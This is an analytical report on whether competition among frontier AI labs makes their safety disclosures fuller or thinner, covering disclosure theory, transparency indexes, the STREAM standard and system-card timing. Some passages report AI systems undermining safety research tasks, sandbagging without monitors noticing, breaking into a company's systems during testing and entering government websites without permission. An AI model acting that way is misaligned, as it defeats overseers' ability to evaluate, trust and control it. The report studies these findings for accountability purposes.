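For unravelling to work, buyers have to notice when a firm is silent and draw the right conclusion. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a laboratory. In each round, a computer gave one player a secret number from 1 to 5. That player could report it truthfully or say nothing, and a second player then guessed it. The second player earned more for a closer guess, while the first earned more for a higher one. In theory, the first player should report any number above 1, and the second should treat silence as a 1.

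That didn't happen, even though participants played 45 rounds and took both roles. Guessers overestimated the numbers that players withheld, and players with low numbers took advantage by withholding them more often than the theory predicts. If a guesser assumes that silence means 2.5, for example, a player with a 2 does better by saying nothing. Jin and colleagues gave no feedback after each round because real customers often never learn the quality that a firm concealed.

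The experiment was much simpler than reading a system card, because participants knew that there was exactly one number and that the other player had it. A customer reading a 200-page card may not know which tests the lab could have run, let alone which are missing. Specialists do better, and reviews that score every lab's reports on the same items make gaps easier to see. In the laboratory, Jin and colleagues found that guessers became more sceptical, and players disclosed more, when they learned how often people with each number had reported it. Nobody can publish quite the same figures for AI, because that would require knowing how dangerous the models were at labs that didn't report.

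The theorem also assumes that a firm already knows its own quality, but a lab can avoid finding out by not running a test. Jin and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work on firms that avoid collecting information so that nobody can later demand it. They also cite a theory that a firm may withhold good news because disclosing it would make later silence about bad news harder to explain. A lab might hesitate to publish a new test result for one model because it would then have to explain leaving that test out for the next.

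Buyers must also be able to check what firms disclose. The players in the experiment couldn't lie, and sellers of ordinary goods face laws against misleading claims. A system card is harder to check. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. A lab could report a true score from a weak test, and few customers would recognize that the test was weak. Competition for trust might then lead labs to publish documents that reassure customers without informing them.

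Outside evaluators could make the claims easier to verify, so a lab that wants people to believe it has a reason to invite them in. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, which is a large investment in credibility. But Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. Until there are, customers will struggle to compare one lab's outside checks with another's.

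Finally, buyers have to agree about what is good. Everyone in the worked example prefers higher quality, but people disagree about what makes an AI model good. A drug company may want a model that excels at virology, while a biosecurity official may see the same score as a warning. Customers also differ on how many dangerous requests a model should refuse. Politics divides a lab's audience further. Kahn reports that officials in the Trump administration ranged from sceptical to hostile towards Anthropic's positions on safety, even as its emphasis on caution was helping it win big business customers.

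Bond and Zeng argue in *Silence is Safest* (2018) that firms may prefer not to disclose when they are uncertain about their audience's preferences. They also cite research in which restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them, while somewhat lower-rated ones did, to stand out from worse competitors. A firm may therefore stay silent because it feels no need to prove its quality.

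Disclosure can also hurt the whole industry, including the firm that discloses. Jin's example, based on work by Milgrom and John Roberts, is a company whose cigarettes are less addictive than its competitors'. The company might not advertise this, because doing so would remind smokers that all cigarettes are addictive. A lab whose model resists misuse better than others could have a similar worry, although some critics suspect that labs talk about danger to advertise how powerful their models are.

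### Voluntary disclosure by health insurers

Jin tested the effect of competition on disclosure among American health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that typically cover care only from participating doctors. Patients find it hard to judge the quality of an HMO's care. From 1991, an HMO could apply for accreditation from the National Committee for Quality Assurance, an independent nonprofit. The committee published its decisions, including refusals. Applying cost $10,000, and preparing cost another $20,000 to $90,000. By the end of 1998, only 36% of HMOs had applied, although these covered 69% of HMO patients.

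Jin compared 901 HMOs across 3,020 counties from 1991 to 1998, controlling for differences in the cost of disclosure and in demand for quality. Counties with more HMOs tended to get their first application earlier and were more likely to have at least one HMO apply. But they were less likely to have every HMO apply, and a smaller share of their HMOs applied on average. Each additional competitor was associated with a 10% lower chance that an individual HMO would make a first application. Participation in a separate public report on quality followed a similar pattern.

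HMOs with very few competitors had a weak tendency to make the same disclosure decision as those competitors. As the number of competitors grew, HMOs became more likely to do the opposite. To rule out the possibility that rivals were simply responding to the same local conditions, Jin also used the decisions of the rivals' sister companies in other areas in place of the rivals' own, and found the same pattern. She interprets this as evidence that HMOs used disclosure to distinguish themselves, with some seeking accreditation and others finding it more profitable to compete in different ways.

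If frontier labs behave like these HMOs, competition will produce one or two unusually open labs early on, but it won't make the rest follow. That would explain why a company such as Anthropic might profit from a reputation for candour, but it would contradict Amodei's claim that its rivals then feel pressure to be as candid. But there are only a few frontier labs, so they may be more like the HMOs with few competitors, whose decisions were more alike. Labs that make similar decisions could race to the top, or they could all stay silent about the same things.

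The study shows a correlation, and Jin warns that it does not prove competition reduces disclosure. HMOs that disclose might prefer to expand into areas with few competitors, which would produce the same pattern. People could also learn about HMOs in other ways.

Defenders of the race to the top could reply that AI labs' most important customers are fewer and better informed than ordinary patients. Jin's account partly supports this. Patients responded to overall ratings but mostly not to detailed measures of quality, whereas Xerox and several other large employers required or requested accreditation before signing a contract with an HMO. Large companies buying AI could likewise insist on seeing a proper evaluation, and many have the expertise to compare suppliers. The drug company Novo Nordisk, for example, evaluated a range of models before choosing Claude to help prepare clinical trial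 reports.

This reply works better for some customers and risks than for others. Anthropic claimed more than 300,000 business customers in late 2025, most of which probably lack staff who can assess a dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users, who are more like the patients than like Xerox. Xerox also had a direct interest in the quality of care, because its employees would receive it. A company choosing an AI model has a similar interest in whether the model is reliable, but not in whether it could help a terrorist somewhere else. Governments have that interest, and they also buy AI. A government that refused to buy from labs with poor evaluations could give labs a commercial reason to report on catastrophic risks.

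## Whether published reports have become more detailed

Competition between frontier labs has intensified since 2023. If it affects how much they disclose, their reports should have become either more detailed or vaguer over that time. Several research groups have measured how much companies disclose, but their results differ, largely because they count different kinds of detail.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

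The longest-running measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other American universities have published since 2023. A foundation model is a large AI model on which companies build many products. A company gets one point for each of 100 pieces of information it makes public about its main model. In the 2025 edition, 34 of these concern what goes into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses it.

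*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) asked 23 companies to submit a report covering every indicator. Seven did so, and the Index team compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic, from public sources. Two team members separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. Companies then saw their draft scores and could correct or add to their disclosures, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

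The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) concluded that transparency had fallen. But the 17-point fall in the average score overstates the change, because the team altered both the questions and the list of companies. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the team adapted the other 36 from old ones, making some of them stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point with an incomplete description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to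 have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

The four companies that the team scored for the first time in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall average down. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average score fell by only about five or six points. Seven of the nine scores fell, but IBM's rose from 64 to 95, and that of Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

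Scores also depend on who writes the report. Companies that wrote their own in 2025 scored about twice as high as those whose reports the team compiled, partly because a company can reveal things that outsiders can't find. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may account for some of its 37-point fall. Its main model also changed from one anyone could download to one the company kept closed. Meta's 29-point fall is harder to attribute to such changes, since Meta wrote its own report in both years. Meta had published a technical report for Llama 2 that described the kinds of harmful request it considered, but it published no technical report for Llama 4.

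The rise in 2024 needs similar caution because the team searched for public information itself in 2023 but asked companies to submit reports in 2024. Through these reports, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This suggests that a public ranking can get companies to disclose more, as believers in a race to the top would expect. However, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

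Some companies did become less open on questions that hadn't changed. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Its system card for GPT-4 described how the company used automated systems and human reviewers to catch people misusing the model, and how it warned or banned them. The card for o3, a later model, gave much less detail about this. Wan and colleagues connect such declines in openness to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. That is plausible, but their data can't separate the effect of this shift from that of other changes.

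### How much of the index concerns safety tests

Only five of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition fall under risks. They cover whether a company discloses the risks it considered, the results of its risk tests, the code and prompts needed to repeat them, which outsiders tested the model before release, and which outsiders it paid to do so. Another five concern safeguards, and one concerns the thresholds at which a company would treat a risk as too high. A lab could therefore lose 20 points for withholding information about data and computing power without disclosing any less about its dangerous-capability evaluations.

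Companies averaged 32% on the five risk indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned three of the five points, Google and Meta one each, and xAI none. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Google, whose report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came out late, was not among them. By contrast, 12 companies published tests of what their models could do. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

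IBM earned all five risk points and the highest total in the index's history, but for a model that cost about $10 million to build. A company with a small model risks less by disclosing how it built the model, and probably has less danger to report. High scores from such companies show that full disclosure is possible, but they are weak evidence of how a frontier lab would behave under pressure.

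The index gives direct evidence that competition makes companies secretive about how they build models. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google withheld the amount of computing used in training because, it said, the figure could help competitors work out its approach. This secrecy affects safety reports only indirectly. Readers can judge a virology test without knowing how much electricity a training run used, but they do need to know how the tested version of the model differed from the released one.

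Some evidence also supports the idea that customers reward openness. The four companies that sell only to businesses averaged more than twice the score of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks and so wants more assurance. But three of those four are small players at the frontier or absent from it, and the fourth, Amazon, scored only 39. All five Frontier Model Forum members that the team scored, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues infer that the big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one.

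The index's website still has the December 2025 edition, which scored models from early 2025, so it doesn't cover changes since then.

A second scoring system shows how much a company's score depends on the questions chosen. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to search for public documents on 50 AI models and judge whether each topic was covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. Three language models voted on each judgement. Safety tests and critical risks made up 45% of the total score. xAI scored about 80%, near the top, although it had tied for last in the Stanford index with 14 out of 100.

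The two results are compatible. Mamirov and colleagues' Atlas gave much more weight to safety topics, and xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on how the model responds to harmful requests and attacks. The Stanford team scored an earlier model, Grok 3, and assigned most of its points to other topics. Even on the Atlas's safety-weighted scale, the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available points for missing or thin information on deceptive behaviour. The Atlas covers a single point in time, though, and a topic can count as detailed even if the test behind it was weak.

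### What a full report would contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations, specifically chemical and biological benchmarks. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Category | Criteria | What readers should be able to find out |
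|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test relates to, which scores would matter, and what a typical question looks like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, in what format, and who or what marked the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the lab tested, with which safeguards, and how it brought out the model's best performance |
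| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their margins of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did, or why the lab used another comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the lab concluded, what would have changed its mind, and whether anyone disagreed |

A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a whole point for meeting its fuller requirement. For the model version, the minimum is to state which versions the lab tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and what safeguards each had. If the lab tested only earlier versions, it must also estimate how their capabilities differed from the released model's to earn the whole point. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of methods, including the prompts, tools and sampling used. The whole point requires much more, such as limits on computing time and,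 if possible, example prompts.

STREAM requires all the information to be in one document. If a benchmark's creators published human scores elsewhere, a lab gets credit for them only if it repeats them in its own report. A lab may leave out dangerous or sensitive details without losing credit if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a lab could earn full marks by describing a poor test thoroughly.

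*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between them, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, including eight in full, and none met the other seven. Counting criteria met in part, the highest score for a single test was 11 of 20 applicable criteria in OpenAI's report (for a test of laboratory protocols), 11 of 23 in Anthropic's and 5 of 19 in Google's.

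The missing items included example questions, full details of elicitation, and a clear account of what evidence would have changed the lab's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported scores on a private set of 33 questions about bioweapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested simple recall or the kind of planning an attacker would need.

Google's report gave no human baseline, so readers could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved on earlier Gemini models but not how good it was. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared the model's scores with published scores from human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is inexact because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

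### How the format of a test can hide progress

A true score can mislead readers who don't know how the test's format affects it, as OpenAI's o3 report shows. OpenAI gave the Virology Capabilities Test to o3 and an earlier model, o1, as multiple-choice questions with one correct answer each. SecureBio recommends asking for every correct answer and giving no credit for an incomplete set. It later tested both models that way.

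| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the one correct answer (OpenAI) | 59% | 59% |
| Pick all the correct answers (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% |

The second format is much harder. On a question with five options, someone who guesses has a 20% chance of picking the single correct answer. If any combination of options could be correct, there are 31 possible answers, and the chance falls to about 3%.

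o3 appeared to be no better at virology than its predecessor in the easier format, but it answered about a quarter more questions correctly in the harder one. A likely explanation is that both models had reached the highest score the easier format allows in practice, for example because some questions were ambiguous, so the test could no longer show an improvement. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. This might explain part of the gap between the formats, but not the nine-point difference between the two models under SecureBio's conditions.

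A reader who wanted to know whether biological risk was rising would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the reported number, even though it was accurate. Nothing here suggests that OpenAI was hiding anything. It stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. In the same report, OpenAI clearly explained a change that made another test harder.

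### Why the missing details are missing

Competition explains some of these gaps better than others. It gives labs a reason to keep their elicitation methods private, but a rival would learn almost nothing from the number of questions in a test or the average score of human experts. Lack of time isn't a convincing excuse either, unless a lab never collected the information. McCaslin and colleagues found, when writing sample entries, that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

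Labs have a different reason not to publish in advance what would change their minds, which is that critics could hold them to it. But evaluation is also a young science, and a lab may reasonably want to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. In 2025, Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but not how the results would combine into a verdict. OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally. The STREAM comparison recommends that labs publish a provisional list of results that would signal higher risk, which they could later revise if they explained why.

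The comparison can't show a trend, since it covers three reports from a few months of one year. It also covers only companies that were already among the most open about chemical and biological testing. It includes an overall impression that reports have become more detailed over time, which is an informed judgment, not a measurement.

### The record in 2026

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's June 2026 card with four of the company's earlier cards and others from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal tools, very large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. The same was true across the industry.

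Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors'. It also gave more about contamination, which occurs when test material gets into a model's training data and inflates its scores, even though it had stopped publishing some details about contamination that it used to disclose.

Simula was more critical of how the card presented bad news. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. The model was also worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs and at handling self-harm. Anthropic reported all of this in the card, but beneath a reassuring headline, so a hurried reader could easily have missed it. The researchers found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

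Newer cards from the three companies compared in 2025 can also be checked against a few STREAM criteria. The judgements here are this report's own. They are much more limited than a full scoring, and an expert assessor might disagree with them.

Anthropic's September 2026 card gives a virology score alongside an expert average and a threshold. These count towards STREAM's criteria on human performance and on which scores would matter. STREAM also requires a label for the model version in each evaluation, but the passage with the score has none.

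OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* is clearer about versions. It labels the models by month of release, so readers can tell the new August versions from the July ones that remained in use. OpenAI also explains that it ran safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the models that way. This detail about elicitation is useful. Those settings are sensible for measuring ordinary behaviour, but they would be a poor choice for a dangerous-capability evaluation, where the aim is to find the most a model can do.

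Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the earlier Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to evaluating ethics and content safety, and for the model's known limitations. Under its single-document rule, STREAM gives no credit for information in another document, because readers may miss it. The rule is strict, and it formally applies only to chemical and biological tests, which Google covers in its separate framework reports. But a reference to an older card also leaves readers unsure whether the lab has reconsidered the older model's limitations or assumed that they still apply.

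The rule can also make the public record look less detailed than it is. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI switched off its filters for biological risks during SecureBio's tests. A lab would get no credit for this information unless it repeated it in its own card, even though a diligent reader can find it in SecureBio's report.

Some recent disclosures go beyond what STREAM requires. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that in adversarial tests the model could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it, which none of STREAM's 28 criteria specifically covers. This matters because a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI published the finding two days after a rival's launch, when it had a strong commercial reason to look safe.

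### Why longer reports are not always better

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 122 pages in Anthropic's card for Claude 4, 36 of them on the most severe risks. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page, lists the June 2026 card at 319 pages. A card can grow because the lab tested more dangers, released more models at once, or added more results that help to sell them, so the increase in length alone doesn't show that labs are reporting safety evaluations in more detail.

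A company can write more while disclosing less. In 2024, AI21 Labs told the Stanford team how much computing power and energy its training had used and how much carbon it had emitted. In 2025, it gave none of these figures and instead described its suppliers' sustainability programmes and linked to their websites. Wan and colleagues found that disclosures had generally become longer, partly because they had asked companies for fuller answers and partly because companies had begun to explain why they wouldn't disclose something. Such an explanation is better than silence because it tells readers that the omission is deliberate, but it doesn't help them check a test.

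Long cards also take time to read, and they now come out often. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the June document another "giant system card" and skims the parts that had changed little since three earlier cards. Skimming is reasonable, but it makes small changes in familiar sections easy to miss. People with less time will read only the summary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* begins with the six most important things to know, which is helpful but gives the company considerable influence over what most readers will remember.

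*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that system cards need extra pages less than they need a more disciplined link between evidence and claims. The 2025 reports support this. One more row in Google's report, giving the human experts' scores, would have shown readers that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed at about expert level or above on all six tests.

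## Release dates, testing time and late reports

A lab racing its rivals might spend less time testing a model or launch it before publishing anything about the tests, and either can happen without the other. In April 2025, OpenAI published the system card for o3 on the day of release, but testers complained that they had been given only days to test the model. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before launch but didn't publish a model card until three weeks afterward.

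### Days instead of months

The Financial Times reported the complaints about OpenAI on 11 April 2025. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the article, eight people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days for their evaluations. Some had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, whereas GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in 2023. The difference matters more because testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months of work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

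The sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. They objected to both the length of the testing and what it covered. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models (training them further on specialised data) to see whether someone could adapt them for purposes such as making biological weapons, but it had done this only with older, weaker models. Its report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for any newer model.

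Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems at the time, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, that no standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story later, a spokesperson pointed to the new version of OpenAI's safety framework. Under that version, OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. OpenAI had therefore made competitors' releases a factor in its own release rules, although it did so in a public document that critics could challenge.

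Eight sources is a lot for a story about one company, and Heidecke seems to have defended the shorter testing rather than denied it. But readers don't know who the eight were, which tests they ran, or how many had worked on both GPT-4 and o3. An outside tester knows when their own access began, but not how long OpenAI's staff had been testing. People unhappy with a process are also more likely to talk to a journalist about it.

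OpenAI's point about automation is partly convincing. A computer can mark a set of multiple-choice questions in hours, so a lab with good software needs less time for that kind of test than it did in 2022. Software speeds up uplift trials and expert red teaming much less, because they depend on people's time. The Financial Times account is good evidence that testers had less time and that some of them blamed rivalry, but it is therefore weaker evidence of how much the results suffered.

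Some testers were still complaining in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks for testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro report

Google's late report is easier to check because most of the events have public dates.

- **Late March 2025.** Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview, boasting that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no card.
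- **2 April.** A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still nothing, as Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out.
- **16 April.** Google published a six-page card, which one governance expert called "meager".
- **27 June.** Google published a fuller version, about three months after the launch.
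- **29 August.** Fortune reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust".

At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models, and to include the results of dangerous-capability evaluations where it could do so responsibly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them.

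In April, Google called any suggestion that it had broken these promises "inaccurate". It said it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, with the final version. The dispute was therefore about whether a preview counts as a release. Google was already making this preview widely available to American college students, so the label seems to have made little difference to anyone at risk from the model. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.

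Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, offered two explanations for the delay. Google might not have finished testing, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until all its users had the model. Google's statement contradicts the first explanation, though outsiders couldn't check the statement. The second fits what Google said about model families. Such a policy suits a company with competitors, because it can attract users with a preview months before anyone can read the full evaluation. But a company without competitors might adopt the same policy to avoid writing the report twice.

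Bankston saw "a race to the bottom". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute also blamed the growing pressure on companies to be first. Both were outsiders and could only infer Google's motives from its behaviour. As another possible influence, Nolan and Kahn mention that the Trump administration had just signalled a much lighter approach to regulation.

Google told the lawmakers that it was keeping its commitments. It also said that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5, although in April it hadn't answered Fortune's question about government testing. Public criticism seems to have prompted this disclosure, and there is no sign that a competitor's better reporting did.

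### Launch dates and card dates

OpenAI also had lapses that spring. It released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, weeks before publishing a card for it. It published no card for GPT-4.1, which it described as "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. Yet it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had stayed below the company's danger thresholds. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 also stayed below them.

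The table compares launches with cards for some of the main releases of 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Launch | Card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | February 2025 | Later in early 2025 | Weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | Late March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | About three weeks |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | Never published |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
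| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | By 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | By 19 February 2026 | None |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026, after a limited preview | One for the preview, one for the full release | None apparent |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None apparent |

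The dates for the two later Gemini models come from Google DeepMind's index, which lists only when each card was last changed. A card last changed on launch day can't have been late, but a later date doesn't show when the card first appeared. The index gives 27 June for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no card in March and only a thin one in April. An on-time card is also weaker evidence of timely safety reporting for Google than for its rivals, because Google reports on severe risks in a separate document.

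Late reports don't clearly cluster around rivals' launches. The three cases of late or missing cards all fall in the first four months of 2025, when competition was fierce and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just become a serious rival. But the closest pair of rival launches in the table came in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released their best public models about two days apart, and both companies had cards ready.

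Within three days in April 2025, OpenAI released one model without a system card and two with one. It faced the same competitors throughout, so rivalry alone can't explain the difference. OpenAI published cards only for the models it thought its promise covered. Google likewise relied on the word "preview" to explain a gap in its reporting. In both cases, a voluntary commitment was vague enough to allow the gap. Rivalry may give labs a reason to take advantage of vague wording, but a clearer promise would have prevented both gaps however strong the competition.

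OpenAI has since become more thorough about minor releases. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and updates for two other models in October 2026. OpenAI also handled the limited preview of GPT-5.6 very differently from how Google had handled its own. It published a card at the start, explained that testing would continue, and issued a new card with the general release. OpenAI made these improvements while rivalry was getting stronger.

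xAI appears not to have published a model card for Grok 4.20. The *Canonical Provider Documentation* that the AI platform Ask Sage keeps for its users lists "no formal card" for the model and refers them to the Grok 4.1 card instead. The list could be out of date, but a buyer who relied on it would be reading about a different model.

Ten releases are too few to settle the matter. A better test would compare how late each frontier model's card was with the number of days since a rival's last launch. Even that might not show much, because labs now release models so often that almost every launch falls close to a rival's.

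### What a release-day document misses

A card published by launch day may report tests of an earlier version of the model than the one released. Suppose a lab keeps changing a model until five days before launch, and a careful outside test takes three weeks. To finish by launch, the testers have to start on a version at least 16 days older than the final one. The lab could stop changing the model during the test, but that would delay the launch, so commercial pressure favours testing an earlier version.

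A former technical employee of OpenAI told the Financial Times that testing an earlier checkpoint instead of the final model was bad practice. OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may often be true, but the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested refused far fewer dangerous requests than the updated one. Testing an old checkpoint can therefore overstate the danger of the released model, or understate it if later training adds capabilities.

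Labs can test the version they release if they allow enough time. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic ran its final rounds of biological tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic (2026) says that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, and that it also watches for trends in earlier snapshots.

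In the same card, Anthropic is unusually frank about speed. Fable 5 came with new filters that detect dangerous requests, and Anthropic writes that it concentrated on making them robust and broad "in order to launch Fable more quickly". It left precision for later, so the filters would block more harmless requests than necessary. In this case, hurrying made the product more annoying for customers but did not make it less safe.

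Two days after the launch, Anthropic corrected the card and listed the changes at the front. Most were small, such as figures labelled with the wrong model name. But the company had also changed one of the safeguards in the meantime and had to rewrite several passages about it, so copies downloaded on release day no longer described the product accurately. OpenAI acknowledged the more general limitation in 2025, when it opened a web page for continuing test results and explained that system cards describe safety "at launch", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

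The larger omission is that safety reports tied to a release don't cover unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that some have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. More than two dozen sources described a debate inside the companies, in which many employees no longer think these models can be released safely and some people want to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

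Most of these sources are anonymous too, but public events support part of their account. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and during a safety test, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, has argued that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable and misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing. If he is right, even a system card published on the day of release would come too late to warn people of that harm.

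Labs have published some information about internal models voluntarily. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused and then partly restored access to a model that was built to work alone for long periods and had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI warned that evaluations designed for shorter tasks may miss what such a model does. Anthropic's risk reports could also cover internal models, since they needn't wait for a release. But a lab that keeps a model to itself has no customers asking for that model's system card, so it has little commercial reason to disclose. It still has a commercial reason for secrecy, because a powerful internal model can speed up its research and rivals would like to know how far ahead it is.

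### The delays of autumn 2026

If competition always pushed labs to move faster, they wouldn't hold models back voluntarily. In autumn 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic did.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and sometimes entered government websites without permission. On 28 September, it announced that it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

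The timing suggests a commercial cost. OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day and would have been an ideal moment to present a new flagship. Its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. But OpenAI also had political reasons to look careful, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump on the day of the conference.

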